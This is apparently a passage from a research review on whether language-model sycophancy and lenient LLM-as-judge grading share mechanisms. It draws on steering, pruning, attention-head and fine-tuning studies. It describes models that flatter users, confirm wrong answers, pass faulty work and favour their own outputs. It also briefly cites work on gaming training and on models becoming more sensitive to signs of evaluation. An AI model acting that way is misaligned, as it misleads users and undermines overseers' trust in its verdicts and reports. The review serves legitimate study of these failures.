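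These results can't show whether any steered grader improved, because Wu and Henriksson compared its marks with those of the unsteered model, not with correct marks. They also used the same α in every model without rescaling the directions, so the small shifts in the Qwen models could be partly due to weaker steering. Measuring how often the same graders pass work with known faults when steered towards candour would answer the question much more directly.

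Steering against a known judge bias can do a lot of unintended damage. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its own summaries of news articles over GPT-3.5's. A majority vote of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers made some steering directions by averaging activations, as above, and others by searching for a vector that made the desired verdict more likely. They did this both with prompts that told the judge which summary was its own and with prompts that didn't. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

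| Method | Wrong choices of its own summary corrected | Right choices of its own summary kept | Right choices of the other summary kept | Correct verdicts, if the three kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Averaging, author named | 97% | 7% | 80% | 61% |
| Averaging, author hidden | 97% | 13% | 77% | 62% |
| Search, author named | 23% | 22% | 17% | 21% |
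| Search, author hidden | 97% | 53% | 50% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on preference pairs | 49% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Three of the four steering methods corrected 97% of the biased verdicts, but the two averaged directions also overturned about nine in ten of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. These two mostly made the judge choose the other summary, whether or not it was better. The best direction kept about half of the correct verdicts, and on an even mix of biased and correct verdicts it would have left accuracy unchanged.

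Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased verdicts but kept far more of the sound ones. However, Barzdukas and colleagues trained the fine-tuned judge on examples of all three kinds of verdict, so its results may be inflated if the test included those examples. The judge chose between two summaries, so none of these results measure leniency. They do show that reporting only the share of wrongful passes that a steered judge now rejects would be misleading.

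Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied scores instead of choices. They added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a claim about who wrote them or what other reviewers thought, and measured how the scores of seven judges changed on a scale of 1 to 10. Cues meant to lower scores had a much larger effect than cues meant to raise them. On average, the negative cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, while the positive cues that raised scores did so by no more than 0.24.

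Claims about other reviewers give mixed evidence on whether judges accept whatever the context asserts. Given a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, Llama 3.1 8B scored it 1.56 points lower on average. Accepting the context's claims would produce this harshness towards good work, but a general tendency to approve would not. However, a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered scores, by about 0.46 points, which neither explanation predicts.

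For three of the negative cues, Xu and colleagues computed a steering direction from the change the cue caused in the judge's activations. Adding the direction when the judge scored an unaltered answer lowered the score much as the cue did, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. They limited the steering strength α so that at least 93% of the judge's outputs remained valid and its ranking of the answers stayed largely intact. Shifting scores without much reordering is suitable for removing an irrelevant penalty, but it wouldn't be enough to correct a lenient judge that can't tell good work from bad.

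These experiments removed undue harshness, and none of the seven biases was sycophancy. In their control tests, random directions of the same strength had less than a tenth of the effect of the correct one. A direction made for a different bias had two-fifths to half of the effect, so the biases overlap but aren't the same. To test whether a sycophancy direction affects judging, researchers could add one to this comparison, using anonymous work with known faults. If it changed verdicts no more than a random direction did, that would be good evidence against a shared mechanism. A larger effect would be harder to interpret, because a direction that simply encodes "no" would also produce it. Researchers would therefore have to check how much good work the judge still passed.

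## Do sycophancy and generous feedback depend on the same weights?

The closest study suggests that sycophancy and generous feedback mostly depend on different weights. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models then gave way to users much less often, but their feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems was no less positive on average. The feedback test was small and didn't involve grading. The same weights also helped the models accept corrections from reliable sources, which judges often need to do.

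Removing weights in this way, called pruning, is a more direct test than steering of whether sycophancy and generous feedback depend on the same weights. Steering can push a model's activity into states it wouldn't normally reach, whereas pruning only removes existing weights. If the weights behind sycophancy also make a model generous, removing them should reduce both.

### How the study chose the weights

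The method comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which used it to find weights that support harmful replies. It gives each weight two scores, both based on an estimate of what would happen if that weight became zero. Let *w* be the weight and ℓ the loss on a particular reply, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply. Then:

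predicted change in loss = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

The derivative ∂ℓ/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.02 and the derivative is −0.5, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.01, which would make the reply about 1% less likely.

The *pruning score* is the average of this quantity over 512 sycophantic answers, half given after a user endorsed a wrong option and half after a user doubted the right answer without suggesting another. A high score means that removing the weight should make sycophantic answers less likely.

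The *preservation score* is the average absolute value of the predicted change over 512 replies that pruning should not affect. Half answered factual questions on which no user had given an opinion, and half followed ordinary instructions. The score uses absolute values because otherwise a weight that made some of these replies much more likely and others much less likely could score zero and look unimportant.

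In each weight matrix, Shapira and colleagues first protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They ranked the rest by pruning score within each matrix, then removed the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in the whole model, about one in ten million of the weights they could have removed. They removed 1,000 weights in every test they report, so the results don't show whether removing more would have changed the feedback too.

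As a control, they also removed 1,000 random weights from each original model. Each random weight came from the same matrix as one of the chosen weights and was of similar size.

### What changed and what didn't

The table shows how often the models yielded to the user on new questions, with the user's statement reworded, and how positive their feedback was on average. Yielding includes both adopting a wrong option that the user endorsed and dropping a right answer that the user doubted. The study also tried steering and two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The "reflective" prompt told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and the "assertive" prompt told it to put truthfulness above the user's approval.

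| | Original | Pruned | Random pruning | Steering | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, yielding | 57.6% | 40.3% | 57.5% | 54.4% | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama, feedback positivity | 49.4% | 49.9% | 54.5% | 45.7% | 25.3% | 34.9% |
| Qwen, yielding | 50.6% | 27.9% | 51.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen, feedback positivity | 42.2% | 47.9% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 29.1% | 21.4% |

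Pruning also reduced yielding in situations unlike the examples used to choose the weights. When a user pushed back on an answer, Llama's rate of yielding fell from 84.7% to 48.6% and Qwen's from 38.1% to 14.8%. Yielding also fell on a set of science questions that had not been used to choose the weights. Neither model lost more than four points on tests of reading, knowledge and coding. Pruning therefore seems to have removed something fairly general about how the models respond to claims, without much damage to their other abilities.

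Feedback positivity rose slightly in both models, by 0.5 points in Llama and 5.7 in Qwen. Steering had mixed effects on feedback, but these results provide little evidence about transfer because steering had barely reduced yielding.

Both prompts made feedback less positive, but both were close to direct requests for harsher feedback. The reflective prompt told the model to point out anything that seemed wrong, and the assertive one told it to point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence. The change therefore may not show that reducing sycophancy makes a model a tougher critic.

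The prompts also lowered some knowledge scores. With the reflective prompt, Llama's score fell from 62.4% to 37.2% on trivia questions and from 57.0% to 35.9% on a broad academic test. With the assertive prompt, Qwen's score fell from 39.6% to 20.4% on the trivia questions and from 67.9% to 52.4% on the broad academic test. Neither prompt lowered either model's score by more than two points on a harder academic test. Adding one of these prompts to a judge might therefore make its verdicts harsher but also make it worse at answering factual questions.

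The results for Qwen are the clearest sign that the two behaviours can change separately. The reflective prompt hardly affected how often Qwen yielded but cut its feedback positivity by 13 points. Pruning nearly halved how often it yielded but left its feedback no less positive. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for agreement and praise, which also suggests that the two behaviours can change separately.

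### How far to trust the feedback result

The study doesn't report how many texts the models commented on, but the total was most likely 124, judging from the percentages. Every mathematics score for both models is a whole number out of 74. For example, 47.3% is 35 out of 74. The scores for arguments fit 22 texts, and those for poems fit 28. Multiples of these numbers would also fit, but they are less likely.

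With so few texts, chance matters a lot. The average weights the three subjects equally, so a different result on one argument moves it by 1.5 points. Random pruning, which should have had no effect, raised Llama's average by 5.1 points, and the change came from five texts. If every text counts equally, Llama's score rose from 60 to 65 out of 124 with either targeted or random pruning.

A rough calculation, which treats the texts as separate random samples before and after pruning, gives a 95% interval for the change in feedback positivity of about −14 to +15 points in Llama and −8 to +19 in Qwen. The true intervals are probably narrower, because the models presumably commented on the same texts both times. If feedback positivity had fallen by the same proportion as yielding, it would have dropped by about 15 points in Llama and 19 in Qwen. Both drops lie outside the intervals, though only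 narrowly in Llama, so the data count against feedback depending on these weights as heavily as yielding does. The data are still compatible with a smaller effect, such as a fall of five points.

It's also unclear how much the models over-praised before pruning. The study took its feedback test from Sharma and colleagues. If Shapira and colleagues also scored feedback against a neutral prompt, a result near 50% could mean that the feedback was more favourable about as often as it was less favourable, which would leave little over-praise for pruning to reduce. If they instead scored how positive each critique was by itself, the score had more room to fall, and the test was closer to a measure of leniency.

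Another possible explanation is the format of the answers. The sycophantic answers used to choose which weights to prune were all option letters, whereas feedback is written in sentences or paragraphs. The pruned weights may matter mainly when a model picks from a list. A pass/fail verdict is more like an option letter than a written critique, so pruning could affect verdicts even if it doesn't affect feedback.

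Another test in the study suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. It measured how often models reversed their verdict under pressure from the user after judging someone not at fault in a personal conflict. Pruning lowered this rate only from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen, a much smaller change than in how often the models yielded on factual questions. Pruning also barely changed scores on tests of whether models validate users' feelings and accept their framing of a problem, but those scores were 88% or higher to begin with, so they are less informative.

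Pruning probably didn't find all the weights that support sycophancy either. The scores treat each weight separately, so they can miss weights that matter only in combination. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* doesn't claim that the method finds the full mechanism behind a behaviour. The pruned models still yielded on 40% and 28% of the questions, so other weights must support the remaining sycophancy, and some of them could also make feedback generous.

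Even a precise result on feedback wouldn't settle the question about judges, because a positivity score doesn't separate deserved praise from leniency. A judge may also be assessing a third party's work, with no user to please. A direct test, which would require no further training, would have the original and pruned models grade anonymous work with known faults and compare their true positive and true negative rates.

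### What the pruned weights seem to do

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of *in-context updating*, the process by which a model revises its answer when the prompt contains new information. On this view, a model that adopts a user's mistake gives the user's statement too much weight as evidence, and approval-seeking plays a smaller part than researchers usually assume. This is close to the account in which models accept any claim in the context.

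The researchers tested whether models agree with a user because they treat the user's belief as evidence or to gain the user's approval. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes adding that a user believed a wrong answer. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the model's reply and could respond, and the other said that only an independent grader would see it. Both said that the model's score depended only on factual correctness.

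The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount whether or not the user would receive the reply. To check that the models hadn't ignored this difference, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply. They also had the models choose between an option that earned points only if the user received the reply and one that earned a fixed number either way. The models understood the difference and used it when it affected their points.

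This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the user seeing the answer. It is weaker evidence that approval plays no part, because the models were told in both prompts that approval earned nothing. The models might also have kept a habit learned in ordinary conversations, where users do see the reply. *No Matter Who You Are* found that the chat format alone can affect sycophancy, and both conditions used a chat. The result implies that hiding a judge's verdict from the author wouldn't stop a claim in the prompt from influencing the verdict.

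The same models also adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when the prompt presented it as the user's belief. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three open models answering medical questions. The more authority the person giving a wrong hint appeared to have, the more often the models followed it.

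Pruning reduced the influence of reliable sources as well as users. The next table shows how far a claim shifted the model towards the claimed answer, in log-odds. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
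| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of a reliable source's corrections by 53% but that of a user's mistakes by only 35%, the opposite of what a developer would want. If the right answer started at a probability of 1%, a correction would raise it to about 82% in the original model (a log-odds shift of 6.14) but to only about 15% in the pruned model (a shift of 2.86). The trade-off was better in Qwen, where corrections still lost 25% of their influence but mistakes lost 42%.

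To test whether the two behaviours relied on the same weights, Shapira and colleagues replaced the sycophantic answers with ones in which the model had followed a reliable source, then repeated the selection. Of the 1,000 weights this picked, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also among the original 1,000. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, 85% of the weights matched in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so even two selections for the same behaviour don't fully match. Weights chosen for answering trivia questions overlapped with the sycophancy weights by only about 1%.

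An overlap of about a third is far too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the question format. The sycophancy and reliable-source examples both used multiple-choice questions with a claim about one of the options, while the trivia questions had neither options nor claims. Some of the shared weights might simply help a model pick whichever option the claim mentions.

Researchers could use the same method to look for weights shared by sycophancy and leniency. They could use cases where a judge wrongly passed anonymous work to select weights, then count how many are also in the sycophancy set. An overlap near 1% would count against the shared-parameter hypothesis, and one near a third would support it. The preservation set would need to include correct passes, or the method could select weights that help the judge output "pass" for any work.

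### Shared heads and separate directions

Other research supports a shared mechanism for several kinds of cue, though not for generosity. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) tested four cues that point to a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact, and a worked example with the wrong label. They reset individual attention heads to their outputs without the cue and checked whether the model returned to its correct answer.

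In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, resetting eight heads together reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In two models, heads chosen using only three of the cues still reversed 60–98% of the changes caused by the fourth. Heads from the same circuit also contributed to yielding to pushback. Resetting them restored 75% of the abandoned answers in Gemma 2 2B and 44% in Llama.

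The circuit mattered much less when the models wrote free-form answers. Resetting the heads reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1% in Llama, compared with up to 7.1% and 5.4% for random heads. This makes it more plausible that Shapira and colleagues' pruning missed feedback partly because of the format. A circuit shared by four multiple-choice cues may also play no role in grading an essay.

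An earlier paper from the same group, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to disagree. For each of seven biases, the researchers computed a direction by comparing a model's activations when it gave in to the bias with those when it resisted. In Qwen, four of the directions were quite similar, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.63. In Llama, the average for the same four biases was only 0.07, about the same as for the other pairs.

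Even so, a direction made for one bias often corrected errors caused by another. In Llama, it corrected 21.9% of those errors, compared with 29.2% for the direction made for the bias that caused them and 0.8% for a random direction. The two papers' findings are compatible if the same heads carry different cues to the answer, while other activity affecting whether the model gives way varies between biases. Neither paper tested leniency, and the earlier one left out the judging task in its collection because it didn't fit the multiple-choice set-up.

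The papers disagree about where the biases come from. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* found that four of five base models changed their answers far less often than the assistants made from them, and concluded that assistant training largely shaped the biases. *Many Biases, One Circuit* points out that base models seldom answer correctly in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. With plain-text prompts, the base version of Gemma 2 9B adopted the wrong answer in 70.5% of cases and the assistant version in 25.1%.

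*Many Biases, One Circuit* also copied the base models' weights for the key heads into two assistants, which barely changed how often they gave way. Fine-tuning Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chats. The final stage of reinforcement learning then increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. The later paper's evidence on origins is stronger because it compares the models in a format that both can use. It suggests that a basic mechanism for following cues exists before any training for approval, and later training changes when and how strongly the model uses it. A general tendency to please is therefore less likely to be the common cause of sycophancy and leniency.

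### What a judge could lose

A judge that has become less responsive to its prompt might make less use of a reference answer. This would matter mainly when the judge's own answer is wrong, because marking correctly then requires it to use the reference answer instead, and pruning weakened that kind of updating.

Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 questions and is mistaken about 20 of them. It follows the reference answer on 18 of those 20 before an intervention against sycophancy, but on only 12 afterwards. It now marks eight questions by its own mistaken beliefs instead of two. On those questions, it passes students who share its mistake and fails students who are right, so the intervention has made it more lenient towards some wrong answers and too harsh on some right ones. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has run this test.

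The same concern applies to tool results. If a program looks correct but fails its tests, the judge needs to give the results more weight than its first impression. In the pruning study, the reliable sources included a tool that returned an answer, and responsiveness fell in nearly every condition.

Other ways of reducing sycophancy may carry the same risk. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models followed a user with how often they followed a trustworthy source, both on questions where following the claim would help and on questions where it would hurt. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but Opus also followed the trustworthy source much less often (27% compared with 98%). Opus might have been more confident in its first answers. Within single models, however, anti-sycophancy prompts and steering lowered both rates, and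 the two drops were closely correlated.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* found a similar drawback to reducing the models' attention to a cue. In Gemma 2 2B, reducing this attention to a tenth of its normal strength removed 75% of the errors caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones.

Pruning seems less likely to harm some other uses of the prompt. Llama could still work out the meaning of made-up labels from examples after pruning. Its score fell from 90% to 88% on one such test and rose from 42% to 43% on another. Its score for answering questions about a passage was also almost unchanged. A pruned judge might therefore still follow a rubric or learn from graded examples. But the model didn't have to give up an answer it already believed in those tests, so they don't show whether it would accept a reference answer.

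Lower responsiveness could even help when the work itself contains a misleading claim. Sun and colleagues' judges relied heavily on agents' own accounts of what they had done, and a judge that gave those accounts less weight might pass fewer failed runs. But if it also gave less weight to screenshots or test results, it could become worse at telling success from failure. Researchers could test this by having the original and pruned models grade the same work with a correct reference answer, an incorrect one and none, then repeating the comparison with true and false claims of success from the work's author.

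## Does a model trained to be sycophantic become a lenient judge?

Training a model to be sycophantic does make it more lenient in one narrow sense, since a small model trained to confirm users' correct answers also began confirming wrong ones. It is unknown whether such a model would also pass more of a stranger's bad work, because no published study appears to have made a model more sycophantic in conversation and then had it grade anonymous work.

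### What training sycophancy in would show

To test this, researchers would use conversations that include no grading to train a model to be sycophantic, then compare its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) as a judge before and after. If the trained model passed more bad work than a control model trained on other conversations, the sycophancy training would be the cause. Comparisons between different companies' models can't establish whether sycophancy training causes leniency.

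The test works best on a judge that starts out strict, because one that already passes 75% of bad work has little room to get worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good work and rejects 90% of bad work. If the training lowers its threshold by half a standard deviation, it will accept 96% of good work and reject only 78% of bad work. If the training instead makes it worse at finding faults and leaves the threshold midway between the score distributions for good and bad work, it might also reject 78% of bad work, but it would accept only 78% of good work. Only the first pattern, in which the judge accepts more of both, suggests that it has become more approving.

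Even if training a model to be sycophantic clearly increased its wrongful passes, that wouldn't show that removing sycophancy makes judges stricter. The judge's original leniency could have had another cause. For example, it may have passed wrong answers because it missed the errors in them.

A model trained on thousands of agreeable replies could also learn to be agreeable in general, and might then grade generously. Training against sycophancy often teaches something narrower. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to ignore a cue in the prompt, and an ordinary grading prompt has no such cue. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) found that retraining models against early forms of gaming, including sycophancy, reduced worse forms but did not remove them.

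### Training models to be warm

In the largest experiment on inducing sycophancy, researchers trained models to be friendlier, and the models became more sycophantic as a side effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

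They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The published paper and the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, both summarise the increase in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increases for each task in the published version are smaller: 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall average was 7.4 points after adjusting for task and model, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models and conditions.

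The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The belief accounts for only about four of those points, since the other seven or so appeared without any stated opinion. Grading prompts don't include a user's opinion, so warmth training is more relevant to judging than a method that affects only opinion-following.

Other results suggest that the effects might not occur with a grading prompt. The warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice academic questions and school mathematics problems, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the academic questions. Their errors appeared in open-ended replies to users, and the researchers had reworded the medical exam questions to sound like a worried relative ("My brother, a 15-year-old..."). A request for a pass/fail verdict is more like an exam question than such a message.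 Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task trigger the errors.

Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the model and condition, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. Llama 3.1 70B improved somewhat, while Qwen and GPT-4o changed little. Warmth training made all five models worse, but cold training clearly helped only one of three. This is some evidence that adding a trait and removing it don't have equal and opposite effects, although the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth.

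None of the four main tasks had a model assess someone else's work. The closest test was a supplementary one on personal advice, where Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models affirmed users when they shouldn't have. An unmodified GPT-4o marked the answers to the main tasks.

The missing experiment could reuse that marking. People had checked GPT-4o's marks on 235 of those answers, so the warm version of GPT-4o could mark the same ones, with the cold version as a control. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers itself, before or after warmth training, and researchers should exclude those in case the judge favours its own work. If the five models contributed equally and half of the answers were wrong, about 94 wrong answers would remain. That is fewer than the 140 calculated earlier, but still enough to detect a large change. The prompt wouldn't identify who wrote the answers, so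 any extra wrongful passes would be leniency in the strict sense.

### Learning to say "correct"

A second line of work comes much closer to grading. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a set of questions about the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. In some, a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The answer is always correct, and the model always confirms it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) expanded the data to 1,000 examples and kept only those in which the user proposes an answer. In one, a user thinks the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32. The model replies "Excellent work!", calls the user's reasoning impeccable, and then works through the steps.

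After this training, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, confirmed wrong answers more often, even though none of the training examples contained an undeserved pass. This is both sycophancy and leniency because the user wrote the answers being judged.

Azarbal and colleagues counted a wrong confirmation only when the model could give the right answer if asked directly. Training also made the model better at divisor problems and at the related task of finding remainders. It became more likely to approve incorrect work even as its mathematics improved, which is hard to explain if leniency is only a failure to find errors. The order of the reply may matter, though. The praise comes before the working in the training example, so the model learns to give its verdict before checking anything. A judge that had to do the calculation first might be less affected.

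Wrongful confirmations also became more common in other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice, with the largest rise in mathematics. But in every case a user was asking about their own claim, and neither study had the model mark an anonymous solution.

The experiment also can't show that sycophancy caused the leniency, because the model was trained directly on the verdicts. After seeing 1,000 submissions that were all correct, a model could learn to say "correct" every time without any inclination to please. To test this, researchers could present the same solutions as anonymous work, train the model to confirm them without praise, and see whether it becomes just as lenient. If it did, the friendly conversation would be irrelevant, and the lesson for developers would be to include bad work in any training data that contains verdicts.

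A result from Wichers and colleagues suggests that praise, at least, contributes little to leniency. They trained a model with an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, then left the instruction out when the model was in use. This method, called inoculation prompting, can tie the behaviour to the instruction, so that the model learns less of it as a general habit. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct mostly reduced the number of wrong solutions it later confirmed. With the same training set, telling it to praise the user made its later replies less flattering, but it generally confirmed wrong solutions at least as often as before.

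A rough formula describes how inoculation is supposed to work:

change in the habit = *k* × (*T*\* − *T*ₛ)

*T*\* is how strongly a fully trained model would show the behaviour, *T*ₛ is how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the instruction, and *k* is how well training under the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose full training would make a model confirm 90% of wrong solutions, and the instruction alone already makes it confirm 70%. If *k* is 1, training under the instruction adds 20 points to its rate on ordinary prompts. A model that starts at 30% and trains without the instruction gains 60 points. In the actual results on the divisor problems, there was a correlation of only 0.57 between how much sycophancy an instruction produced and how well training under it prevented sycophancy. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much better at preventing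 it than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Inoculation could still be an unusually good control for testing how models judge. The inoculated and ordinary models learn from identical replies, but the inoculated model ends up less sycophantic. If the ordinary model also passed more bad anonymous work, differences in the training replies could not explain it.

### How far corrections spread

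Azarbal and colleagues also tried to prevent the sycophancy by mixing in examples where the model corrects a user. The model's habit of confirming users' answers had spread from divisor problems to capital cities, but only corrections about divisors prevented sycophancy on divisor problems; corrections about capital cities did not. Across their experiments, added examples helped mainly on similar topics.

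If the same holds for judges, a developer who trains a model to correct users about facts shouldn't expect it to reject more faulty code, even if training it to flatter users would make it accept more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrections made up less than a quarter of the data and competed with direct training on divisors. The results also varied a lot between training runs.

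Sycophancy training can affect behavior well beyond agreement with users. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that the models became more sensitive to signs of being evaluated. They told models to add optional labels to Python code if they suspected an evaluation, then measured how well each model distinguished prompts written in an AI researcher's style from prompts in an ordinary user's style. Better instruction-following could also raise that score, so the result isn't clear proof of a broad change in character.

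The result raises the question of whom a sycophantic judge would try to please. When the work is anonymous, no author is present, but the judge may still defer to the person requesting the grades. If the grading prompt suggests that this person expects faults, an agreeable judge may become stricter. Researchers should therefore vary what the requester seems to want. Otherwise, an unchanged pass rate could mean either that sycophancy doesn't affect grading or that deference to the author and deference to the requester cancelled out.

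### The stage at which sycophancy appears

If sycophancy and leniency share a cause, they should tend to appear at the same stage of a model's training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before preference training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a large increase during preference training in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The table shows both sets of results for that model. Social sycophancy here means excessive validation, avoidance of direct advice and acceptance of the user's framing.

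| Test | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to escalating rebuttals (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Yielding to one short challenge (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |

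Differences between the tests could explain much of the disagreement about yielding. Yang, Zehr and colleagues asked mathematical and medical questions and followed each answer with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cited sources. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then challenged each answer once with a statement such as "That's wrong!" A model that already gives in to most forceful rebuttals may still have room to get much worse at resisting a mild one.

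The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points and yielding to escalating rebuttals by 4.1 points. Both rose more than they had during preference training. Social sycophancy fell by about a point, and yielding to a single challenge stayed about the same. So leniency could not be matched to any single stage.

Blank and colleagues traced the rise in yielding to the models that wrote the training replies. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often. Almost none of the data involved a challenge. Of the examples, 4% had more than one turn, and only 11 examples included a factual correction by the user.

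Preference training of this kind rewards whatever makes a reply more typical of the preferred writer than of the rejected one. For a reply *y*, the implied reward is:

ln[*p*(*y* from the preferred writer) / *p*(*y* from the rejected writer)]

The student therefore learns the difference between its two teachers, including differences that can't be seen in any single reply. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. A student that yielded 12% of the time before training yielded 35% of the time after training with Qwen3-32B preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were swapped. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone raised the rate less than half as much as preference training did.

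The swapped labels are the best evidence here that removing sycophancy can have the opposite effect to inducing it when both use the same method. But that student also learned to prefer a much weaker model's replies, so it may have become worse in other ways.

In Tülu 3, preference training did not by itself increase yielding. Yielding fell slightly during the official preference training, which used replies from a mixed pool of models. It more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with the two Qwen models' replies to the same prompts.

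Neither study had its models grade work, so neither traced leniency to a training stage. Researchers could do so by having the published OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models from each stage grade work with known faults. If leniency depends on the same parameters as yielding to a mild challenge, it should rise during OLMo 3's preference training and stay level or fall slightly during Tülu 3's.

The 15 students would provide an even better comparison, because they share a starting point and a set of prompts. A correlation between their sycophancy and their leniency would avoid much of the confounding that affects comparisons between companies' models, but not all of it. The larger teachers are usually more capable as well as more sycophantic, so a student might become both a better judge and more sycophantic. A teacher might also pass on its leniency as a judge separately from its sycophancy, and the two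 traits would then rise together without sharing any parameters. Researchers would have to test the teachers as judges too, and look for pairs of teachers that differ in sycophancy but not in leniency or skill.

Blank and colleagues conclude that the students had not simply learned to agree more in general. If they are right, this kind of induced sycophancy may be too specific to affect a judge's verdicts. However, removing up to 60,000 suspect examples barely reduced the effect, so the training signal must be spread widely through the data.

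### When the judge's rubric teaches agreement

Influence can also run from a judge to the model it trains. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues described earlier. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics rewarded it. The rubric for supportiveness penalised replies that challenged the user's position, and the one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

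Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of its replies when trained on scores from these rubrics, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. Agreeable rubrics raised the rate by about 2 points and their opposites lowered it by about 1, but the neutral figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so the difference between the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite in all 20 pairs. The average gap widened throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

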